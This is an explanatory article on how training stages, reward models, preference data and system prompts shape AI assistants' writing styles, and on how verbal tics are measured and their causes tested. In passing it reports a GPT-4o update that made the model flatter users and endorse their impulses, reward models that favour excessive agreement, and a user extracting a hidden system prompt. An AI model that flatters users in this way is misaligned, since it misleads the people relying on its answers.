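# Where the writing styles of AI chat assistants come from: training effects, deliberate fine-tuning and system prompts

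## How a chat assistant is trained and prompted

AI chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Their developers have trained them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Each assistant has a recognisable way of writing, so two assistants can answer a question with the same facts but differ in vocabulary, sentence length, use of headings and warmth towards the reader. A model's style signature is the set of words, sentence patterns and layout habits that identifies text as that model's. A verbal tic is a single word, phrase or pattern that a model uses far more often than people do.

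In 2026 users began discussing the style of the Claude models and named it Claudish. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says Claude uses compact technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" to describe complicated relationships very concisely. *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives plain translations of lines from conversations with Claude. For example, "The files argue back, the talk doesn't" means that written files can contradict a live discussion. ChatGPT had other habits, including the goblin metaphors discussed in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

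Users disagree about whether these styles are deliberate. When Claude Opus 4.7 turned terse, The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026) cited Anthropic's release notes, which had announced a more direct tone, and concluded that the change was intentional. *Have you ever noticed Claudish speech?* (2026), a blog post, treats the style as a probable by-product of reinforcement learning, as if the model's private reasoning had carried over into its answers. Hillebrandt, in an online forum, suspects a change in a document on Claude's character that Anthropic uses in training, from a version of about 10,000 words to one of about 30,000. These explanations concern different steps in making an assistant, and more than one could be right.

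### From base model to assistant

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of its models, along with the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. One of these models, Olmo 3 Instruct, is an ordinary chat assistant, and its training followed the usual order of stages.

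Training begins with a network whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining the developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of

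−log p(next token, given all the tokens before it).

This formula gives almost no penalty for a confident correct prediction and a large penalty for a confident wrong one. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, along with a collection of academic PDFs.

Pretraining produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It has no settled voice and continues a text in the style of its opening, whether that is a contract or a teenager's diary. The model learns many styles in pretraining, some much more common than others, and later training draws on them.

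Even so, base models have sometimes already learned from assistant-style prose. Between pretraining and the later stages, Ettinger and colleagues trained their model on 100 billion tokens of selected data, a phase they call midtraining. They deliberately included instructions with answers and written-out reasoning. Recent web pages also contain plenty of text that earlier assistants generated. A model may therefore pick up some of its phrasing before developers start training it to be an assistant.

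All training after the base model is called post-training, and it takes much less time than training the base model itself. For the larger version of Olmo 3 Think, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developers provide requests, each paired with an answer they consider good, and the algorithm adjusts the weights much as in pretraining, except that the model is normally trained to predict only the tokens of the answer. Whoever writes the answers determines their style as well as their content. If the examples open with a compliment and close with an offer of further help, the model learns to do both, whether or not the developers cared about either.

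Either people or models can write these examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Training one model on text generated by another is called distillation. Olmo 3 Instruct learned to use outside tools partly from 200,000 simulated sessions. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to generate the entire sessions, including the assistant's messages. The sessions were meant to teach tool use, but they also contained the OpenAI models' phrasing.

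Preference training uses a different kind of material: judgments of which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard sequence, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays it out, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to a prompt and people rank them. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the ranking. A common formula ties the scores to the choices:

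P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead should win about 73% of the time. Once the reward model is ready, the assistant generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to increase

average score − β × KL(assistant, reference model).

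The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A high β largely preserves the old style, while a low β allows any habit that the reward model happens to score well.

Such habits can get in because a comparison records only which answer won, not why. When a rater picks an answer because it is correct, its bullet points and opening phrase are also counted as preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that pairwise comparisons may hide how strong a preference was, and that a language model used as the judge may pass on its own biases. The preferences can also come from outside the project. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses a ready-made public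 reward model for open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists, so those preferences come from somebody else's data.

Developers can also leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the model's weights so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues used DPO with rejected answers from a weaker model than the one that produced the chosen answers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they also controlled the lengths of the answers in the pairs to encourage concise replies, so they made this decision about style entirely through the choice of data.

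The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which come from tests of correctness, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. During training, the model generates many rollouts, which are answers or whole working sessions to be scored. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass a test worth one point, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above it and a failing one is 0.25 below. After rescaling these differences, the algorithm makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely.

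That includes tokens that don't affect the result, such as the remarks between steps and the wording of the closing message. Over many tasks, a phrase that appears equally often in good and bad attempts should stay about as common as it was. A phrase or manner that appears more often in successful attempts becomes more common, whatever the reason. For instance, if terse notes left more room for the actual work, they would become more common, even though the test measures only the work.

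The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as selecting from what a model already produces. On that view, a verbal tic has to occur occasionally before a reward can make it frequent. The book credits pretraining with knowledge, SFT with form, preference tuning with taste and reinforcement learning with judgment. This division is too simple for style, because rewards for correct code also affect wording. The book also notes that people who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning, in which case there may be no later step where anyone compares responses for their prose.

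Commercial developers go through the stages more than once. OpenAI released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the year after launch, each with new post-training that combined reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. OpenAI says the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. Developers can also use answers from one round of training as examples in the next. An assistant's style is therefore specific to a version, and a change between versions can have several causes at once.

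### The system prompt

Once a version of the model is finished, its weights stay fixed, but the company running the assistant can still influence how it writes through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. The model receives the instructions and the conversation as one sequence of tokens and predicts what follows, so an instruction to be brief makes shorter replies more probable. Such instructions work well because post-training included a lot of practice in following them. That training differs between models, so the same prompt can produce different prose from two models.

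Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared successive versions and found instructions in the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise" and to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He concluded from a conversation with the model that Anthropic also adds blocks for particular tools and features, which do not appear in the published text. Businesses that build products on Claude write their own system prompts, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises them that even a single sentence assigning the model a role affects its behaviour and tone.

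Prompts are much quicker to change than weights. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. On a Sunday night the company edited the system prompt, which reduced the harm while the faulty version was still in use. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

### Intended or unintended, weights or prompt

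Arguments about assistant styles often confuse whether a feature of the writing is deliberate with whether it comes from the weights or the system prompt. A feature is deliberate if somebody at the developer aimed at it. Noticing a habit after release and leaving it alone does not count. If the feature persists when the prompt is removed, it comes from the weights; if it disappears, it comes from the prompt. All four combinations occur or can occur, so a style that comes from the weights may be deliberate.

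| | Carried by the weights | Carried by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Short answers from Olmo 3 Instruct, which Ettinger and colleagues sought through their preference data | Brief answers from Claude Fable 5.1, in response to a line in its system prompt |
| **Unintended** | ChatGPT's goblin metaphors | Bullet points in an answer because the writer of the prompt happened to use them |

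The case at the bottom right, an unintended effect that disappears with the prompt, is the least familiar. Anthropic warns in its prompting guide that a prompt's formatting may influence the answer's, and suggests removing Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) from a prompt to get less of it in the answer. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a sample answer about a skateboarding axolotl, and Willison wonders whether this will make the model slightly more likely to bring up axolotls. That is speculation, but such an effect would be an example of this case.

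A model's weights and its system prompt can both affect the same habit. For example, Anthropic banned the word "genuinely" in a system prompt. It would have had little reason to do so if the model seldom used the word without the ban, so this deliberate instruction is also a sign of an unwanted tendency in the weights.

Evidence about what developers intend comes mostly from what they write down. Anthropic trains Claude with the help of a long document describing the values and character it should have. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says the document was published partly so that people can tell intended behaviours from unintended ones. The document specifies style only loosely. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith hope for warmth, directness and "a playful wit balanced with substance and depth". Thousands of different phrasings would fit that description, and the training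 examples and rewards determine which ones the model produces.

A company can therefore intend the outline of a style without intending every detail. OpenAI wanted one of ChatGPT's optional personalities to be playful and nerdy, but nobody there asked for it to mention goblins. Anthropic announced a more direct tone for Opus 4.7, but The Closing Window found its answers harder to follow on complex work, which no developer would intend. So it is easier to tell whether a company chose a single feature, such as the length of the answers, a favourite word or a kind of metaphor, than whether it chose the style as a whole. Askell and Carlsmith call Anthropic's training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and think it likely that parts of Claude's character will not fit their description of it.

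## How a writing style is measured and its cause tested

### Counting a verbal tic

To show that a phrase is a verbal tic, a researcher counts it in the model's text and in comparable text by people. The usual measure is a rate ratio:

rate ratio = (uses per million words of model text) / (uses per million words of human text).

Suppose a researcher collects 500 questions from a programming forum, with answers that people wrote before chat assistants existed, and asks a model the same questions. The model's answers total 200,000 words and contain "load-bearing" as a metaphor 60 times, or 300 times per million words. The human answers total 150,000 words and contain it three times, or 20 times per million. The model's rate is therefore 300 / 20 = 15 times the human rate.

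The choice of human text and of questions can change that ratio a great deal. If the researcher had used newspapers as the human text, and the metaphor appeared there once per million words, the ratio would be 300 for the same model. If the questions had been about renovating houses, both sets of answers would often mention literal load-bearing walls, and a program that only matches strings would probably find a ratio near 1.

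Published figures have this problem too. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared how often 24 features appeared in the output of 13 models and in a large general collection of text. Headings were on average about 169 times as common in the models' output. Mahapatra attributes much of this excess to the fact that most documents in a general collection are not answers to questions. Em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, appeared at only 18% of the baseline rate.

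Answer length affects the share of answers that contain a phrase at least once, which *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls response incidence. The invented model writes 400 words per answer, so if its uses of "load-bearing" occur at random, about 11% of its answers contain one. At the same rate per word but 1,200 words per answer, the share would be 30%.

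Genre can even reverse the result. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted corrections made for emphasis, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", in texts from three Claude models and in human writing. The models used more of them than people did in speeches (33.5 versus 14.9 per 10,000 words) but fewer in informal questions and answers (1.3 versus 8.2). These results are tentative, because neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once, and most of the human speeches are at least a century old.

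Boggia also checked an Italian version of the counting program by hand. Real examples of the figure made up 82% of its hits in model text but only 17% in human text. At those rates, a measured model-to-human ratio of 2 would mean a true ratio of nearly 10, assuming the program misses the same share of real cases in both kinds of text.

The prompt can also distort measurements, because a phrase in the question or the system prompt makes the same phrase more likely in the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to record the exact model version, the instructions and the conversation history, and to compare the model's text with human text of the same register and purpose.

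Ratios of model to human use are also hard to interpret when people rarely or never use a phrase. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which compares matched human and model text, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the English model texts and never in the human ones, so the ratio is undefined. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) avoids this problem by adding half an occurrence to each count. If a word appears in 40 of 100,000 model texts and in none of 100,000 human texts, the adjusted ratio is 40.5 / 0.5 = 81. If one human writer had used the word, the ratio would be 40.5 / 1.5 = 27. The difference between the counts would fall only from 40 to 39, so it is worth reporting both the ratio and the difference. *Antislop* (2025) reports that one model's fiction uses the name "Elara" at 85,513 times the human rate, a ratio that is so high partly because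 people almost never use the name.

### Comparing assistants with each other

Counts can also distinguish one assistant from another. In 2025 the linguist Karolina Rudnicka described such a comparison in Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*. The material was an existing dataset of hundreds of short texts on diabetes by ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, all of nearly the same length. Rudnicka used the Delta method, which the scholar John Burrows introduced in 2001 for attributing texts to authors. In its standard form it takes the most common words and computes

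Delta = average of |z(word in text A) − z(word in text B)|,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a word's frequency lies above or below its average. A smaller Delta makes a shared author more likely.

A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. The distances for a tenth of the Gemini texts were 0.84 from the whole Gemini set and 1.45 from the ChatGPT set. Each sample was part of the set it most resembled, which lowers that distance a little, but the gap is wide. The vocabulary also differed. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse. "High blood sugar" appeared 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's.

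The comparison is good evidence of two distinct styles on one topic. It does not show that either style is unusual among people, and a request for simple language could produce some of the same differences. Rudnicka suggests possible causes, such as a model priming itself with words it has already used, but did not test them in this comparison.

There is less evidence about newer models. In April 2026 Wu and colleagues released a study that scored eight models on a "Verbal Tic Index", using 160,000 responses. The index combined the share of responses with a tic, repetition, narrow vocabulary and flattery, so two models could reach the same score in different ways. By October they had revised the work into a review that proposes a way of measuring tics but doesn't give the model families a common score. The April rankings are therefore a poor basis for conclusions.

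The revised review finds that the better-designed studies cover earlier models, while evidence on current ones comes largely from individual users' posts, which often omit the full prompts and outputs. The same model name can also refer to different systems. In September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the service behind its MiMo models without changing their names, so users who compared their observations that week may have been describing different systems.

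### Six tests of cause

A high ratio shows that a habit exists but not where it came from. To find the source, researchers can remove the system prompt, compare the base model with the post-trained one, compare checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from successive training stages, score paired answers with the training reward, search the training data, or retrain the model with one thing changed.

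Removing the system prompt helps separate its effect on style from that of the model's weights. Programmers can do this by using Claude through an API, an interface for software. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the Claude apps' prompts do not apply there. If Claude still uses a phrase without the app's prompt, that prompt can't be the only cause. A phrase that disappears may still depend partly on the weights, since another model might never have produced it from the same prompt. The test can't show which stage of training was responsible. Anyone with an API account can run it, but putting the prompt back is harder because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt and uses others in many chats.

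An apparently empty prompt may also contain hidden text. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, which suggests that OpenAI had supplied it. The date still appeared when Willison added his own system prompt. Another user extracted what seemed to be the hidden text, which included a setting for verbosity. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quotes a hidden prompt with defaults for formatting, length and tone. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can check every token that goes into it.

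Another way to test the cause of a habit is to tell a model to stop. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, instructed twelve models to avoid Markdown. Headings and bullet points nearly disappeared, but em dashes remained in every company's models except Meta's, at up to 9.1 per 1,000 words. Some models kept using em dashes even when explicitly told not to, which suggests that the habit is in their weights.

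Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show whether a habit predates post-training. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave both versions of several models the openings of human-written articles, essays and stories. They kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. So the recognisable style is not common to all language models. The result does not show which habits the detector responded to, or which part of post-training caused them.

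Mahapatra compared four pairs of models and reached the opposite conclusion, finding no statistically clear difference in how far they departed from the baseline. Four pairs are very few for such a test, and the average ratio rose in three of them, in one case from 8 to 105. Freeburg's own comparison found that the tendency towards em dashes was already there before RLHF, so the answer may well differ from habit to habit. Outsiders can't run this test on Anthropic's and OpenAI's current assistants because the companies have not released the base models.

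Copies of a model saved at successive stages of training allow a finer comparison. The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows copies of one version of Olmo 3 saved over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Anyone with suitable hardware could count how often a phrase appears in each copy's output.

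In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y" across training checkpoints. It became more frequent at SFT in all five model families they examined, and again at DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint. But ten of the twelve checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times for people and between 2.4 and 8.7 times for five commercial models. The rise therefore occurred in models that mostly use the construction less than people do, and something else may have produced the much higher rates in the commercial models.

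Each stage also combines a method with a set of data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the answers of 13 Olmo 3 models varied in meaning. The Think models lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and little at DPO. The Instruct models lost 38% at SFT and another 23 points at DPO. Both lines used the same sequence of methods on different data. A change that appears at SFT therefore can't come from later stages, but it could come from the method, the data or both. For Claude or ChatGPT, outsiders can only compare public releases, and the company may have changed many things between them.

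Researchers can test whether the reward used in training favours a habit by using it to score pairs of answers with and without that habit. Peng and colleagues took answers containing "not X, but Y" and changed only the order, to "Y, not X". Excluding ties, three of five public reward models scored the original higher in 68 to 77% of comparisons, even where the context did not call for the contrast. A fourth weakly favoured the original, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. The first three still favoured the original, at 73 to 78%, in pairs that a separate model had rated equal in quality.

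If a reward model gives the same score to two versions of an answer that differ only in wording, it did not directly favour either wording. With checkable rewards, however, a phrase can still spread if it accompanies successful attempts, even though two answers that differ only in their remarks get the same score. To detect this, a researcher has to compare unedited outputs from the same task, as OpenAI did when it investigated mentions of goblins, but those outputs also differ in other ways. Outsiders can test public reward models, but only the company can score answers with the reward it used for its own assistant.

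Searching the training data shows whether the model had examples to learn from. In public preference data, Peng and colleagues found that the share of answers with the Mandarin construction was 14.7% higher among chosen answers than rejected ones in one dataset, and 26.5% higher in another. If a phrase is missing from the fine-tuning examples, the model cannot have copied it from them, though it may have generalised from similar phrases. Finding the phrase can leave it unclear whether the examples caused the habit, because a developer who reuses the model's own answers will find its existing habits in the data. Outsiders can search the data of open projects such as Olmo, but not that of Claude or ChatGPT.

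The strongest test of a cause is to retrain the model with one thing changed. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on verbs that can appear in two patterns, like "give the book to her" and "give her the book". They varied how often each pattern appeared for ten verbs and used ten others, with balanced data, as a control. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points. When they tripled the conventional pattern, a score for avoiding the unconventional one rose by 0.73. The score fell by 0.43 when they made the two patterns equally common and by 0.29 when they tripled the unconventional one. It barely moved for the control verbs.

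Repeating each training run is important because, with one model per setting, it is hard to tell an effect from luck. Mahapatra trained four small models from scratch, changing only a setting that encourages a model to spread its probability over more words. As the setting rose from 0 to 0.1, 1 and 5, the average ratio went from 0.63 to 0.96, 2.16 and 0.78.

Peng and colleagues propose testing the cause of the Mandarin construction by starting from the same fine-tuned model, keeping the amount of training fixed, and editing only the preference pairs that contain the construction. A university group could do this with a small open model. If the construction stayed just as common, those pairs would not be its cause in that model. Only the developer could repeat the experiment on a commercial assistant, at much greater cost, and even a clear result would not show whether anyone had wanted the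 construction.

### The objection from exposure

An OpenAI employee known as roon objects that these styles are ordinary and irritate people only because they see so much of them. This is plausible, because most writers have favourite phrases, but readers seldom spend long enough with one writer to tire of them. Someone who works with an assistant all day may read tens of thousands of words in the same style.

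In the invented example, a person who reads 1,000 words a day from the model sees "load-bearing" about twice a week, while a programmer who reads 30,000 sees it nine times a day. The two might disagree strongly about the same prose.

Frequency counts can test whether a style is ordinary only if they use the right baseline. Peng and colleagues found the Mandarin construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in text from commercial models as in human text, but the human text pooled many writers, which evens out their individual habits. Rudnicka noticed the same mismatch when comparing ChatGPT's essays with those of many people. An individual newspaper columnist might also use a pet phrase 15 times as often as the average columnist. It would be fairer to calculate a ratio for each human author and see where the model falls among them, but none of the counts above does this.

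One reply to roon is that models use the constructions they use most even where they don't fit. When the models wrote "not X, but Y", Peng and colleagues judged that nothing in the context had raised X in 24.1% of cases, compared with 12.1% when people wrote it. But they had only 33 human uses to classify, so the human figure is based on four cases.

Another reply is that a style can be hard to understand. If it slows down someone reading it for the first time, exposure cannot be the whole problem. The Closing Window makes this kind of complaint about Claude Opus 4.7, and Wu and colleagues cite a similar one about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both are individual impressions, and Wu and colleagues recommend measuring reading effort separately from whether the model completed the task.

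Repetition across answers partly supports roon. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), the most common four-word opening accounts for 2.7 to 4.4% of story openings for the median model and 22% for the most repetitive one. Someone who read 50 stories from the most repetitive model would expect to see that opening 11 times, though it might look normal in any one story. Reading many stories makes the repetition noticeable, but the same reader would see less of it from a model with more varied openings.

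Counts cannot show how much any of this annoys people, and Peng and colleagues did not measure readers' reactions. To test roon's explanation, researchers could give the same passages to daily users of an assistant and to people who have hardly read its prose. If only the daily users disliked the passages, that would be good evidence for the explanation.

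## How preference training selects words and sentence patterns

### From a slight preference to a habit

Preference training can make a phrase common even if the raters liked it only a little. In RLHF, training raises the average score from the reward model, while a penalty of strength β keeps the assistant close to its reference model. A standard result gives the point where the two balance:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z.

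The old probability comes from the reference model, the reward is the answer's score, and Z is the number that makes all the new probabilities add up to 1.

When a little probability moves from answer B to answer A, the gain per unit moved is the difference between their rewards. The penalty per unit is β times the difference in how far each answer's probability has already risen, measured as log(new probability / old probability). At the optimum, the gain equals the penalty for every pair of answers, so log(new / old) must equal reward / β plus a constant that is the same for all answers. Taking exponentials gives the formula.

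Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the reference model's answers, and an answer with the phrase scores 0.3 higher than an equally good answer without it. The odds of seeing the phrase start at 1 to 99. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20, and the phrase ends up in about 17% of answers. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 4.5, and the phrase ends up in about 4%.

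Under the usual formula linking scores to choices, a small advantage of 0.3 means that raters pick the answer with the phrase 57% of the time. The phrase can end up in a sixth of all answers without any rater wanting it that often. Raters see one pair of answers at a time, so their choices don't reflect how tiresome the phrase becomes by the twentieth answer.

If a developer uses the trained model as the new reference and trains again with the same rewards, the phrase's odds rise by the same factor again. Two rounds at β = 0.2 therefore give the phrase the same 17% probability as one round at β = 0.1.

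DPO is derived from this formula, so in principle it reaches the same balance without a separate reward model, but actual training can miss that balance. Boggia used DPO on 570 pairs of answers to teach a model to avoid emphatic corrections such as "This is not a course. It is a journey." The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its rate of such corrections in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Some developers also drop the penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has none, so the formula does not apply there and the reward itself does not keep the model near its earlier style.

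### Overused words

After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became more common in scientific writing. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether preference training caused language models to overuse such words. They compared the base version of a small model from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, with the Instruct version, whose post-training included DPO. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 and had them write the rest.

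The Instruct model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The ratios for the rarest words are unreliable, since 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words is only one or two occurrences. Some words, such as "radar", made the list only because a few of the abstracts were about them. The general pattern is much more reliable. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

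Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like the words that had become more common. They had the Instruct model write many versions of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how heavily it used these words. They chose 30 pairs of versions of nearly equal length, one with many of the words and the other with few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding nearly half of them, mainly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

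That corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, it would raise a phrase's frequency from 1% of answers to 2.6%, and at β = 0.03, to about 20%. So a preference this slight could produce a habit, but only with a weak penalty or several rounds of training. The advantage is also for a whole set of words, so any single word presumably contributes less.

Chance is harder to rule out than the reported p-value of less than 0.01 suggests, because that test treats the ratings as independent even though each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors from an even split.

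The word with the largest increase, "nuanced", is an exception. Participants chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and suggest that the word may have stood out. By the time of the experiment, participants may have learned to associate it with AI, whereas the people who rated answers for earlier models had not. The experiment did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing any of 21 well-known AI words.

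### Grammar

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found, with a larger set of texts, that post-training also changes grammar. The researchers used 12,000 human texts in six genres, from academic articles to television scripts. They gave about 500 words of each text to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and to the base and Instruct versions of two sizes of Llama 3, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. A program then measured 66 features of vocabulary and grammar to compare each model's continuation with what the human author wrote next.

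GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. Its sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" contains two. The model used nominalisations (nouns like "development" that are made from other words) 2.1 times as often as people did, and the passive without a named agent only about half as often. The Instruct versions of Llama also overused participial clauses and nominalisations, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

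The vocabulary showed the same split. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models also overused some words, but this looks accidental. The smaller one used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single text.

At least one difference from human writing arose before post-training. All four Llama models, including the base versions, which had no post-training, joined clauses with words such as "and" more often than people did. Both GPT-4o models did so less often than people.

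Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a related change outside prose. Using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, they measured how much probability each model gave to what each person did, for instance when deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Models tuned to follow instructions predicted people slightly worse than their base models did, with an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. Models trained for reasoning did worse by 0.14. Language tasks had some of the largest gaps.

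These experiments mostly record button presses and choices, so they provide little evidence about any particular phrase. They do suggest that the change in writing is part of a wider move away from human behaviour. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on people's responses in such experiments, and it predicted people's behaviour on new tasks better, by 0.28 standard deviations. So further training can make a model more human-like if it rewards human-like responses.

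### What raters and reward models favour

If raters do prefer certain words, there are several possible reasons. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young, and that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chat assistants existed. Preference training may therefore have sped up an ordinary change in the language. Others have suggested that the words are common in the English of the countries where many raters live, but follow-up work has not confirmed this. The preference could also come from the job itself, because someone skimming an unfamiliar text may take an impressive word as a sign of quality. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

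Raters may also like text simply because it is familiar. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who call this typicality bias and hold it partly responsible for the narrowing of models' writing. The reward formula shows how it could work. Suppose raters' choices add α × log(old probability) to each answer's score, so that answers the reference model was already likely to produce get a bonus. Among equally good answers, training then gives

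new probability proportional to (old probability)^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, training squares the old probabilities and rescales them. For example, if a model begins 1% of its answers with one stock phrase and spreads the rest over 990 other openings at 0.1% each, squaring gives 0.0001 for the stock phrase and 0.00099 in total for the others. After rescaling, the stock phrase begins about 9% of answers, even though no rater especially liked it. Typicality bias is a weaker explanation for a word like "nuanced", which the base model hardly used. A word that is rarer than its alternatives would become rarer still, unless raters also liked it for some other reason.

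The reward model can then exaggerate what raters prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list-like structure, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. It traces these biases to the reward models' training data. If the chosen answers contain more lists than the rejected ones, a reward model can use lists as a shortcut for predicting the choice. Reinforcement learning then favours lists. Juzek and Ward cite research on bold type and emoji in which subtle differences in the preference data led to substantial differences in the trained model's behaviour.

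A language model that serves as the judge might also pass on a preference for predictable prose that it acquired in its own training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Zephyr, two families of open models. Each checkpoint chose between two short stories from the other family. When asked which story was better, the trained judges showed an estimated preference for the more predictable one that was less than one percentage point stronger than the base model's. The test used only ten story prompts, so it could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

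Training made the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked which text was more creative, one Zephyr checkpoint chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. A developer who used that judge to improve creative writing would be rewarding scrambled text.

### "Not X but Y"

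Writers used the "not X but Y" correction long before chatbots existed. In the Atlantic article *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, Oremus (2026) finds it in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* and in a slogan for frozen pizza. Laurentia Romaniuk, an OpenAI product manager, told Oremus that ChatGPT uses the pattern too often and that the company is working to broaden its repertoire, so OpenAI evidently did not want the pattern to be this frequent.

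One possible source of the pattern is pretraining data. Boggia argues that the web contains a lot of advertising copy and many motivational posts, where sentences like "We do not sell products. We build experiences" are normal. A model that learns from such text will be able to produce the pattern. But Boggia has not measured how common the pattern is in training data, and calls this source only plausible.

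Before fine-tuning, the open models that Peng and colleagues tracked used the Mandarin version of the pattern less than they did afterward, and mostly less than people do. So web text can explain why models know the pattern, but something later in training has to explain why commercial models use it so much.

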